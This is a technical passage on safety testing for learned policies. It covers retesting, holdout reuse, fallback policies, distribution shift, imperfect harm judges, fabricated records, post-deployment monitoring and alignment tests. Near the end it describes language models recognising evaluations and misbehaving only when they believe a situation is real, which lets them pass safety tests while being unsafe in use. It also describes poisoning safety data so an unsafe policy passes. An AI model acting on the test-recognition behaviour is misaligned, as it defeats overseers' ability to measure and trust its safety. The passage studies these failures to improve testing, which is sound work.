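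In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method produced improvements more often than the 2015 algorithm or a test of the single best-looking policy, and the error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 500 records or fewer, testing the single policy worked better. Sawarni and colleagues used only synthetic data, and the advantage may come as much from the candidates being cautious as from testing five of them.

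### Choosing a procedure

As with the bound, the designer has to choose one procedure before seeing the safety results. The studies above suggest the following choices when the user will deploy one policy.

| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| One candidate is clearly ahead on ample candidate data, or there are only a few hundred records in total | Test one candidate at the full δ |
| A few candidates with no obvious order | Holm |
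| Any number of candidates with a reliable order, such as distance from a safe baseline | Fixed-sequence testing |
| Many similar candidates and a large sample without rare, extreme harms | Simultaneous bounds |
| Hundreds or thousands of candidates on a fixed list, with a strong signal | Holm, or a split with about a quarter of the data for the search |
| Thousands of candidates on a fixed list, with a weak signal and thousands of records | SNPL |
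| Rare, severe harm | Clopper–Pearson p-values with Holm or fixed-sequence testing |

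## What to do when no candidate passes

Even a good procedure often ends in No Solution Found. In the insulin example, a candidate that truly removes three bad days in every hundred fails the safety test about 43% of the time with 600 days of safety data. The patient still needs insulin, the candidate may well be safe, and the test has used up the safety data. The physician can keep the current settings, restrict the new policy to stay closer to the old one, collect fresh safety data, or retest on the old data under an error budget planned in advance.

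### Choosing the fallback

Keeping the current policy is safe only if that policy meets the constraint, as the earlier example from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* showed. The agents in that study are programs that check permissions before acting, for instance before writing a file. A language model repeatedly rewrites them so that the checks use fewer resources. Each generation has three programs, the current one and two proposed revisions, and the system runs the one that uses the fewest resources among those that pass the tests.

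At least one program passed in 407 of the 432 pools the study analyzed, so the choice of fallback mattered only in the other 25. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in 14 of those pools and a program with some other error in 11. Restoring the original program gave a correct one in all 25. The 14 unsafe cases came from three lineages, all edited by the same model, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent failures would be. The original programs were also correct by design, so the result was largely determined in advance.

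An old policy can stop being safe when conditions change. In another experiment, the permission rules changed after four generations. For each of 72 histories, the researchers took the program that had most recently passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and 15 had other errors. The study therefore recommends *validated rollback*, which means returning to an earlier program only if it passes the current tests, and pausing if none does. In 24 further histories, a rule change invalidated every stored program, including the originals. Pausing prevented unauthorized actions until the language model produced a working revision. This took one generation in 23 cases and two in the other.

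A person with type 1 diabetes can't safely stop taking insulin, so the fallback might be doses that the physician sets by hand rather than a pause in treatment. The current settings are easy to check because the records were collected under them and need no reweighting. If hypoglycemia occurred on 20 of 400 independent days, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at δ = 0.05 is about 7.2%, which is below a limit of 8%.

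Choosing a fallback is separate from choosing where to resume the search. One experiment took 42 programs that had failed and ran six more generations of revisions, with language models editing either the failed program or the original. Editing the failed program left 14 of the 42 lineages unsafe, while editing the original left only one. Two stronger models repaired nearly all of the programs from either starting point.

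### Restricting the new policy

Between the fallback and the failed candidate there is a range of compromises. *Conformal Policy Control* gives a way to choose one. It limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe policy does:

restricted(a|s) ∝ min( new(a|s), β × safe(a|s) )

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy uses setting A on 80% of days and B on 20%, while the new policy uses A on 40% and B on 60%. B controls blood sugar more tightly but causes hypoglycemia on 15% of the days it is used, compared with 5% for A. The safe policy therefore causes hypoglycemia on 7% of days and the new policy on 11%. With β = 0.5, the formula gives the safe policy. With β = 1, the restricted policy uses B on a third of days and causes hypoglycemia on 8.3% of days. With β = 2, it uses B on half of days and causes hypoglycemia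 on 10%. From β = 3 upwards, the formula gives the new policy unchanged.

The method chooses β from held-out records of the safe policy:

1. Start with a β so small that the restricted policy equals the safe one.
2. Raise β in steps. At each step, reweight the records to estimate the restricted policy's harm, and include one imaginary record with the worst possible harm.
3. Stop when the estimate exceeds the tolerated level α, and use the last β that met it. If none did, run the safe policy.

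This controls *expected* harm, averaged over future days and the datasets the procedure might have received. A safety test instead guarantees that the returned policy exceeds the limit in at most a share δ of runs. Suppose the limit is 9%. A procedure that returns a policy with 5% harm in 80% of runs and 25% harm in the rest has an average harm of 9%, but it exceeds the limit in 20% of runs. Conversely, a procedure that returns a policy with 9% harm in 95% of runs and 100% harm in the rest satisfies the safety test's guarantee at δ = 0.05, although its average harm is 13.6%.

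Controlling the average takes less evidence than giving a high-probability guarantee. With 400 unweighted days and a limit of 9%, controlling the average allows 35 harmful days, even with the imaginary record counted, while Clopper–Pearson at δ = 0.05 allows 26. *Conformal Policy Control* reports a similar difference in an experiment on filtering false claims out of medical answers. A related method that controls the average share of false claims kept more true claims than Learn then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee.

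The theorem for restricted policies also contains an extra term:

expected harm ≤ α + max( α, B − α ) × ε

Here B is the worst possible harm, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one record changes. With α = 0.09, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is about 0.108, which is above the limit. The proof also requires a starting policy that is actually safe, a stable environment and exact weights, but the implementation only approximates the weights.

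A guarantee on average harm suits problems where failures are frequent but each does little harm. In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without restriction, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate restriction, which still allowed an infeasibility rate above 60%, improved the results slightly. Such a rate may be reasonable when an infeasible proposal wastes a laboratory test, but not when it harms a patient.

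A physician who wants the usual 1 − δ guarantee can choose several values of β before testing and run a fixed-sequence test, starting with the smallest. Restricting a candidate after it fails and testing the result on the same records counts as an ordinary retest.

A limit on the ratio can also bound harm without new data. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds a new policy's probability of breaking a safety rule using its maximum ratio to a safe base policy. For a single decision, if no action becomes more than 1.25 times as likely, harm can't either, so a harm rate of 7% rises to at most 8.75%. Over many decisions the ratios multiply, and this simple bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

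### Fresh safety data

The physician can also try again with new records. The used safety records can be added to the candidate data, as long as the next test uses only records that nobody had when choosing the next candidate. The original proof then applies to the new attempt, because everything seen so far, including the failed result, counts as candidate data. The physician may therefore study the failure closely. An average of −0.03 with a bound just above zero suggests that the candidate needed more records to pass, while an average of +0.04 suggests that it was bad.

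The error level still applies to each attempt separately, so to keep the total within 0.05, the physician has to divide that 0.05 among the attempts. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the physician can start at 0.025 and halve the level for each new attempt, to 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. These levels add up to less than 0.05 however many attempts there are.

Dividing δ adds fairly little to the safety data each attempt needs. For the candidate that removes three bad days per hundred, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,100 safety days with the full δ, 1,400 on the first attempt under the halving plan, 1,700 on the second and 2,000 on the third. Collecting fresh data for every attempt is the greater burden. Even 1,400 days is nearly four years for one patient, which makes it tempting to reuse the old safety data.

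### Why "retrain until it passes" voids the guarantee

Suppose the physician adjusts the settings after each failure and retests them on the same 600 days, always at δ = 0.05. This raises the risk of accepting an unsafe candidate, even if a colleague runs the tests and reports only "pass" or "fail", which reveals little about the records. The process stops when a candidate passes, so it selects one that looks good on those particular 600 days. Each unsafe candidate tested adds another chance, of up to 5%, that one will pass by luck.

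To find the right correction, one can count the candidates that the physician might have tested. The first doesn't depend on any answer. The second may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possibilities. The third may depend on two answers, which gives four. With T tests, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

The physician sees only one path through this tree of candidates. But if the candidates depend on the safety data only through the test's answers, the whole tree is fixed before the first test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that a Bonferroni correction for all 2^T − 1 candidates is therefore valid.

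If the physician always stops at the first pass, most branches of the tree can't occur. The tenth candidate can only be the one that follows nine failures, so ten attempts involve ten possible candidates, and testing each at δ/10 is enough. The full tree is needed when testing continues after a success, such as when a company keeps updating a product. The table shows the margin for 600 safety days with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a total δ of 0.05.

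| Attempts | Candidates if testing stops at the first pass | Margin | Candidates if testing continues | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.027 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.038 | 31 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.042 | 1,023 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.046 | 1,048,575 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.051 | about 10^15 | 0.14 |

Retraining until a candidate passes can be valid only if the designer sets the maximum number of attempts beforehand, counts every attempt, and tests each candidate at a stricter level. The physician must also learn nothing about the safety data beyond whether each candidate passed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* gives the general rule. If the earlier answers fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, so the error probability of the next test is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. A score with about 1,000 distinguishable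 values takes ten bits, so one such score can reveal as much as ten pass/fail answers, and a chart of the failed cases can reveal far more.

The same paper uses this counting argument for a method called SparseValidate, which works well when surprising answers are rare. Fifty pass/fail answers can come out in about 10^15 ways, but only 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 of those include at most two passes.

### Testing one candidate as records arrive

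A physician who wants to keep the same candidate and wait for more data can't rely on repeating the ordinary test each day. If the physician reruns a t-test at δ = 0.05 after every new record, and the records keep coming, the test will eventually pass a candidate that is exactly on the limit.

A *sequential test* stays valid no matter when the tester stops. One kind works like a series of bets against the candidate being unsafe. Suppose a candidate counts as safe if it causes harm in fewer than 1% of trials, and the designer hopes its true rate is about 0.2%. The tester starts with 1 point. Each harmless trial multiplies the points by 0.998 ÷ 0.99, about 1.008, and each harmful one multiplies them by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2. The candidate passes if the total ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 points at δ = 0.05.

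If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. An unsafe candidate's points therefore can't grow on average, whatever stopping rule the tester uses. This means they reach 20 in at most one run out of 20, a bound known as Ville's inequality. If they reached 20 more often, a tester who stopped there would average more than 1 point, which is impossible.

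A test that can be stopped at any time needs about a fifth to a quarter more trials than a Clopper–Pearson test of fixed size. With no harmful outcomes, the candidate passes after 373 trials instead of 299. With one harmful outcome it needs 574 instead of 473, and with two it needs 775 instead of 628. In exchange, the designer doesn't have to decide beforehand how many harmful outcomes to allow for.

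This covers only one candidate. If the physician changes the settings, the new candidate has to start again at 1 point with its own share of δ. At a share of 0.025, it would need 40 points.

### Methods for reusing the safety data

Some methods allow the search to respond to many results from the same held-out records. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors describe a *reusable holdout* called Thresholdout. An analyst submits a quantity to average, such as the harm under a candidate, and the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. (The paper's introduction has it returning the training average with noise, presumably a slip, since the analyst already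 knows that average.)

The noise limits each record's influence on the answers, much as it does in SNPL. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out records. But it can handle at most about the square of the number of held-out records in cases where the averages disagree. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this restriction.

These guarantees are too loose to be useful for a safety test with a narrow margin. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives an explicit error bound for Thresholdout that, at 95% confidence, is at least 4.5 times the threshold. For the bound to match the margin of 0.027 in the insulin example, the threshold would have to be below about 0.006. But the averages over 400 candidate days and 600 safety days typically differ by about 0.026 by chance, so most questions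 would produce a difference above the threshold and count against the limit.

Feng and colleagues designed methods for smaller datasets, with updates to medical software in mind. Their methods release only "approved" or "not approved" and reallocate the error level between tests using graphical procedures like those in Learn then Test. A designer with a total δ of 0.05 could, for example, give 0.04 to the first test. If the update fails, the next test gets 0.008 and the one after that 0.0016. If the first update passes, the next test gets 0.032 of its 0.04. A plain Bonferroni correction over the tree of possible pass/fail results for 15 tests would give each test only about 0.0000015.

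In one version, the test can also be less strict for an update that closely resembles one that has just failed, because it has little additional chance of passing by luck. Another version requires developers to write down an exact plan for future updates. Nobody sees how the planned updates perform on the test data, but the closer the real updates stay to the plan, the smaller the correction.

To show the danger of uncorrected reuse, Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who deliberately overfits. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, each nudging one irrelevant number in the model, and kept going in any direction that the test approved. With 100 test records and a 10% significance level for each change, the developer got at least one bad change approved in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the model's AUC,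 a measure of how well it ranks cases, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept this error rate to 10%.

In a second simulation, the developer honestly retrained the model on new data and could test 15 updates on 800 records. Plain Bonferroni approved two updates on average, recycling the error level after each approval raised this to 4.5, and the versions that allow for similarity reached 5 and 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. Most of the gain comes from recycling, which requires an approval, so a physician facing one failure after another would only use up the error budget.

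### DAEDALUS

The repeated version of the 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues shows how easily these issues get mixed up. They called it DAEDALUS, after the father who urged Icarus to be careful. It works in rounds:

1. Run the most promising policy accepted so far for a fixed number of episodes.
2. Put a fifth of the new episodes in the candidate data and the rest in the safety data.
3. Search the candidate data for one candidate, and test it on the safety data at level δ.
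4. If it passes and looks better than all the accepted policies, accept it and clear the safety data. Otherwise, keep the safety data and return to step 1.

After a candidate fails, DAEDALUS tests the next one on the old safety records plus some new ones. This is a form of retraining until a candidate passes, although the search for candidates never uses the safety records. The probability of accepting an unsafe policy is at most δ in each round, so the probability of accepting one over k rounds is at most kδ.

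The paper instead gives the limit over k rounds as min{1, 2δ}, which doesn't depend on k and can't be right in general. If three rounds each test an unsafe candidate that has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one error is 14.3%, which is more than 2δ = 10%. The 2 is probably a misprint for k, because capping the limit at 1 would be pointless for 2δ at any sensible error level, whereas kδ exceeds 1 after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, 900 episodes in batches of 50 make 18 rounds, so the correct limit is 0.9, which is almost no guarantee for the run as a whole. To keep the total at 0.05, each round would need a level of about 0.0028.

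DAEDALUS2, the variant described earlier, never clears the safety data and also uses them to decide which accepted policy looks best. Thomas and colleagues recommend it, although their theory covers it only until the first change of policy. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), includes a diagram of how the safety data influence later candidates.

DAEDALUS2's error rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on a simple grid problem and on ad targeting. But the performance curves for advertising average only ten trials, and ten error-free runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per run. The starting policies also left much room for improvement, so many of the candidates were probably safe anyway. Measuring how much harm the reuse does would require supplying candidates just below the performance floor and counting how many pass.

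The repeated algorithm, DAEDALUS2, makes better use of data than a single search and test. With 200 episodes on Mountain Car, it reached an average score between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single search and test. Each accepted policy generates records that are more informative about even better policies.

### How much reuse misleads in practice

Test data are often reused without correction. Dwork and her co-authors give the example of the ImageNet image-recognition competition, where people typically use the held-out set many times and adjust their models in response. The worst-case calculations probably overstate the damage. Feng and colleagues cite research from 2019 that assumes developers don't deliberately exploit the test and that successive models are similar.

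Similarity between candidates can greatly reduce the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose a developer tests 50 candidates at δ = 0.05, all exactly on the limit. If the results are independent, at least one passes 92% of the time. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about one run in six. This is still more than three times the stated error rate, and a developer can't count on such a high correlation when the search makes large changes.

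More recent evidence comes from agents that rewrite themselves, such as those in the study by Gao and colleagues described earlier. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* compares programs on familiar and unfamiliar tests after many rounds of selection. In 48 histories of 60 edits each, selection with up-to-date scores always produced a program that was fully correct on the study's original type of test. On independently built tests with new combinations of events, only 43 of the 48 programs were fully correct, and three were unsafe. In a related set of runs with 100 edits, 42 were fully correct and six were unsafe.

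These failures can't all be attributed to reuse, because the independent tests also contained more complicated situations. A program chosen after a single test might have failed the independent tests too. Isolating the effect of reuse would require fresh tests of the same kind and difficulty as those used for selection.

A designer who expects many attempts can avoid relying on such estimates by splitting the safety data again. In the insulin example, the physician could treat 300 of the 600 safety days as candidate data, use them as often as necessary, and keep the other 300 to test the final choice once. The margin for that test would be 0.038 instead of 0.027, the same as for five planned attempts on all 600 days. But the number of attempts on the first 300 days would no longer affect the guarantee, and the physician could study every failure in detail.

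## How a candidate can pass and still be unsafe

A safety test limits how often an unsafe candidate passes by luck. But a candidate can pass with a valid bound and still be unsafe if conditions in use differ from those in the safety data, or if the test measures something other than the harm people care about. Collecting more safety data of the same kind won't fix either problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

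### The population changes

Suppose a hospital tests a dosing policy on records from many patients, with 80% of the days from adults and 20% from teenagers. The policy causes hypoglycemia on 4% of the adults' days and 12% of the teenagers' days, or 5.6% overall, well below the limit of 8%. A second clinic then adopts the policy, but 60% of its patient days come from teenagers. The overall rate there is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.8%, which exceeds the limit even though the policy is no worse for any individual patient.

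Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, call this *demographic shift*. The groups' shares change, but everything within each group stays the same. Their method, Shifty, weights the harm in each safety record by the future share of that record's group divided by the group's share in the data. In the example, adults' days get a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and teenagers' days get 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The weighted average is 8.8%, so the candidate should fail. If the user knows only a range, such as 20% to 60% teenagers, Shifty computes the bound for the worst mix in that range.

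The reweighting adds noise, so in this example the test needs about 2.7 times as many days as it would if the records came from the second clinic. A wide range also makes the test reject candidates because of mixes that may never occur.

The experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints required fairness between races, and the proportions of men and women changed after training. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms returned models that were fair on the original population but often unfair on the new one. Shifty's failure rate stayed below the permitted 5%, and its models were as accurate as those from the ordinary Seldonian algorithms. Shifty needed slightly more data to avoid returning No Solution Found, and when given only a range for the new proportions, it often returned No Solution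 Found for the harder constraints.

The researchers ran only 25 trials for each amount of data, and even with no failures in 25 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. They also constructed the new populations to satisfy Shifty's assumption. If the second clinic's teenagers also eat differently from those in the records, the weights can't correct for that.

A change in the mix of patients is fairly easy to notice, since the clinic can compare its patients' ages with those in the safety data before anyone is harmed. This is harder with language models because no short list of groups describes all prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* mentions two ways its guarantee could weaken after release. Harmful prompts that were rare in training could become common, and users could rephrase requests to avoid detection.

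### Conditions drift

Conditions can also change gradually while the records accumulate. Suppose a candidate's hypoglycemia rate would have risen steadily from 5% to 9% over the year the records cover. The average is 7%, which meets a limit of 8%, but the rate is already 9% by the end of the year.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replace the average with a forecast. Their algorithm, SPIN, treats harm as performing worse than the baseline. Its safety test works as follows:

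1. Reweight each past episode to estimate how the candidate would have performed in it.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time, and extend it to a future episode.
3. Randomly flip the signs of the errors around the curve to create many alternative histories, and use them to calculate how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Do the same for the baseline, with half of δ for each policy. Accept the candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

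SPIN was tested on a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin sensitivity changes, and on a simulated recommender system whose user has seasonal interests. The table shows how often each method broke the safety constraint on the recommender problem, where the target was at most 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
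| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test failed most often when drift was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that the estimates still look reliable under slow drift, whereas fast drift makes them so noisy that the test seldom approves a new policy.

SPIN's rates are slightly above 5% in two columns. Its bounds are only approximate when data is limited, and it reuses old safety data in later tests. Without drift, its average improvement over the baseline was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. With drift, it improved on the baseline by 0.18 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the ordinary test.

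Plotting the estimates over time will often reveal this kind of drift. But no forecast can predict a sudden jump, such as one caused by a change of insulin pump. Chandak and colleagues exclude such jumps from their guarantee, along with changes that the policy itself causes.

### The harm comes later

A policy can cause changes that the test never measures. For example, a bank's program may accurately predict who will repay a loan, but the loans it approves may leave some customers worse off two years later. Testing its predictions on stored cases would not detect this, because the customers' later finances depend on what the bank did with the predictions.

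*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents THEIA, a Seldonian algorithm that constrains such repercussions. THEIA needs records of an earlier model's predictions and of what later happened to each person. To estimate the later outcomes under the candidate, it uses importance weighting, which requires the earlier model to have made its predictions partly at random, with known probabilities.

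One experiment used data on young people leaving foster care in the United States. The task was to predict who would find a full-time job, assuming the predictions might influence financial aid. For each of two racial groups, a constraint required outcomes to be no worse than under the old model, with an error level of 0.1. In 500 trials THEIA never returned a model that broke either constraint, so its true failure rate in this setting is probably below 0.6%. Ordinary fairness algorithms always broke at least one, which is unsurprising because Weber and colleagues had given them different constraints, based only on the predictions.

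The young people's records were real, but a formula generated the repercussions by mixing the prediction with random noise. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known effect from data, but it gives little evidence about how such predictions affect people. THEIA was slightly less accurate than the other algorithms when data were scarce, and it needed about an eighth of the available records to return a model 90% of the time. It returned No Solution Found more often when the predictions had little influence on the repercussions.

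The larger problem in practice is probably the delay. To certify effects that take five years to appear, the bank needs records that are at least five years old, and its customers may have changed since then. If it uses a shorter follow-up, it will miss some of the harm. The weights may also be wrong if one person's outcome depends on the predictions for others, for instance because easier credit for everyone raises house prices.

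### The measured harm is a proxy

The guarantee in High-Confidence RLHF covers the average score from a learned cost model, so a candidate can pass and still be unsafe if that model is wrong about what people would consider harmful.

A simpler judge, which only marks responses as harmful or harmless, makes the size of the problem easy to calculate. Let p be the true rate of harmful responses, s the share of harmful responses that the judge flags (its *sensitivity*), and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Then

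flagged rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the judge misses 30% of harmful responses and makes no false alarms, a model with a true rate of 1.4% has a flagged rate of 0.98%. With enough data it will pass a test with a limit of 1%, however small δ is.

People can label a sample of responses to measure the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to correct the estimated rate, and its confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both the test and the labels. Solving the equation above for p gives the correction:

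p = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

A safety test can ignore the judge's false alarms, which is simpler and errs on the side of caution. It then divides an upper bound on the flagged rate by a lower bound on the judge's sensitivity s, the share of harmful responses it flags. Suppose the judge flags 50 of a model's 10,000 responses, and in a separate sample it flagged 140 of 200 responses that people had labelled harmful. Without correcting for missed harmful responses, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.63%, below a limit of 1%. With δ split equally between the two bounds, the flagged rate is at most 0.66% and the sensitivity is at least 63%, so the true rate could be as high as 1.04% and the model fails. If the judge had instead flagged 700 of 1,000 labelled harmful responses, the bound would be 0.98% and the model would pass.

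Finding enough harmful responses to label is difficult. If 0.7% of the model's responses are harmful, people would have to read about 28,000 responses to find 200 harmful ones. Taking harmful responses from older models would require less reading, but the judge may miss more of the new model's harmful responses than it does of theirs. This is especially likely in High-Confidence RLHF, because training uses the same cost model as the test and so favours harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

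People can instead read a random sample of the candidate's responses that the judge did not flag. If they read 1,200 and find no harm, the judge has missed harm in at most 0.31% of responses. Adding the earlier 0.66% gives a bound of 0.97%, without relying on the judge's record with other models. But if the judge misses 30% of harms, the sample would contain two or three harmful responses on average, and the candidate would usually fail.

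Human labels have errors too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats them as correct and assumes that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents another way to correct a judge, but warns that the correction inherits flaws in the labels and may not protect groups missing from them.

### The average hides a badly treated group

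Suppose a policy harms 0.5% of people in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and 8% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.875%, so the policy meets a limit of 1% even though it harms the smaller group at eight times that limit.

An imperfect judge can hide differences in safety between groups, even when each group's results are examined separately. If 1% of responses are harmful in both English and Swahili, but the judge flags 90% of the harmful responses in English and only 50% in Swahili, the flagged rates will be 0.9% and 0.5%. Swahili will appear safer because the judge misses more of its harmful responses.

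The direct remedy is a separate constraint for each group. As with the hospital's five patient groups, this doesn't require splitting δ if the aim is only to accept or reject the whole policy, but it does require enough records from each group. Certifying a rate below 1% takes at least 299 harmless trials, and a random sample needs about 6,000 people to include 299 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Collecting extra records from small groups is usually cheaper.

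If a group has too few records, THEIA returns No Solution Found for everyone. Weber and colleagues present this as a safeguard against favouring well-represented groups. Missing data can therefore also keep everyone on a worse policy, which gives the user a reason to collect them.

Setting a separate safety constraint for each group protects only the groups on the list. Five yes/no characteristics define 32 combinations, and a policy may treat one combination badly while treating each broader group well. Someone has to decide before the test which groups matter. Complaints that come mostly from one kind of user are a sign that the list was too short.

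### Someone corrupts the data

A safety test can also pass an unsafe policy because some of the records it uses are false. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) asked how many false records this would take. For both a small grid problem and a diabetes simulator, they chose a policy worse than the baseline, generated 1,500 genuine records, and added fabricated ones designed to do as much damage as possible.

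With ordinary importance weighting, 49 fabricated records, about 3% of the total, were enough to raise the policy's chance of passing from about 0% to about 100% in both problems. A single record was enough with weighted importance sampling, because that method divides by the sum of the weights, so one record with an enormous weight can almost determine the average. Ordinary weighting took more fabricated records only because its Hoeffding margin, which grows with the largest possible weight, was so wide.

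An unsafe candidate can pass even if nobody attacks the system. Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 records could come from one morning with a misconfigured insulin pump.

Panacea, a defence against false records, caps the weight of every record. The user states the largest number of false records to guard against and how much distortion to tolerate, and the algorithm calculates the cap. On the diabetes problem with weighted importance sampling, a strict setting raised the number of false records needed to get an unsafe policy through the test from one to 65. The cap also reduces the weights of some genuine records, which lowers the estimated performance, so the procedure keeps the baseline more often. The guarantee no longer holds if there are more false records than the user allowed for.

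Tests on unweighted yes/no outcomes are much more robust, since each record counts only once. A designer who fears that the records omit up to two harmful outcomes can add two to the count of harms. Certifying a harm rate below 1% then takes 628 apparently harmless trials instead of 299.

### The candidate recognises the test

The safety test relies on a policy behaving the same way in testing as in use. That assumption is reasonable for a bolus calculator, which applies one formula to whatever numbers it receives. But a language model can respond to small clues in its input, including clues that it is being tested.

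Suppose a model gives harmful responses in 0.1% of cases when it classifies a prompt as a test, and in 5% of cases otherwise. If it classifies 90% of test prompts as tests, its harm rate in the test is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, so with enough test data it passes a 1% limit. If it also classifies 5% of real prompts as tests, its harm rate in use is about 4.8%.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. These figures describe models from early 2025, so they may understate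 what newer models can do.

Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles against deception before it acts, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

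More realistic tests help, even if the model still recognises some of them. In the example above, the model passes only if it recognises at least 82% of the test prompts. If better tests reduced that share to 50%, the measured rate would be 2.55% and the model would fail. However, this assumes the model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. A model that misbehaved only when it was almost certain a situation was real could pass all but the most realistic tests.

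Evaluators can make tests more realistic by replaying real users' prompts to the candidate without sending its answers to anyone. This raises privacy problems, and it works better for single answers than for long tasks, where someone has to simulate the files, websites and people that the model would interact with. If the harm rate rises as the tests become more realistic, this suggests the earlier results were too favourable. If it doesn't rise, the model may be safe, or the tests may still not be realistic enough.

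### Monitoring after deployment

After release, the user can observe the policy in the conditions where it is used. The records collected then come from the new policy, so they need no reweighting. Monitoring can therefore reveal changes in the population, drift, and effects that no earlier policy produced, and its records can be used in the next safety test.

Monitoring can detect an unsafe policy only after some harm has happened. The betting test described earlier can be reversed to raise an alarm when there is strong evidence that the rate of harm exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true rate in use is 2%. The monitor starts with 1 point, doubles its points after each harmful case and multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.99 after each harmless one. It raises an alarm at 20 points. If the true rate is 1% or lower, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor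 runs. At 2%, the alarm takes roughly 800 cases on average, during which about 16 people are harmed, twice as many as the limit allows.

A policy that starts out safe and then becomes unsafe takes longer to catch, because the monitor loses most of its points during the safe period. The user can restart the monitor at regular intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If the harm takes six months to appear, another six months of patients will receive the policy before the first 800 outcomes are complete.

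A gradual release limits the damage if an unsafe policy passes the test. A hospital could use the new policy for 5% of its patients until the first results are in, though if the policy is good, this delays the benefit for everyone else. The hospital also needs a fallback that is still safe under current conditions.

Monitoring can miss some faults for the same reason the test missed them. A monitor that uses the same judge as the test will miss the same harms, unless people regularly read a sample of the responses it passes. A bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Where a single failure can kill someone, monitoring may not reveal the fault until someone has died.

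## Using an alignment test to select AI models or to train them

An AI model is *aligned* if it acts as its developers intend, including in situations they never tested. Developers who have a test for misalignment can hold it back until training is over and reject any model that fails, as in the two-stage pattern, or they can train the model to pass it. In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that using the test to reject finished models is a good idea but that training on it is doomed, although training on it may seem more efficient because the test then helps to improve the model as well as judge it.

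### MacDermott's argument

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and only one in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its weights would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

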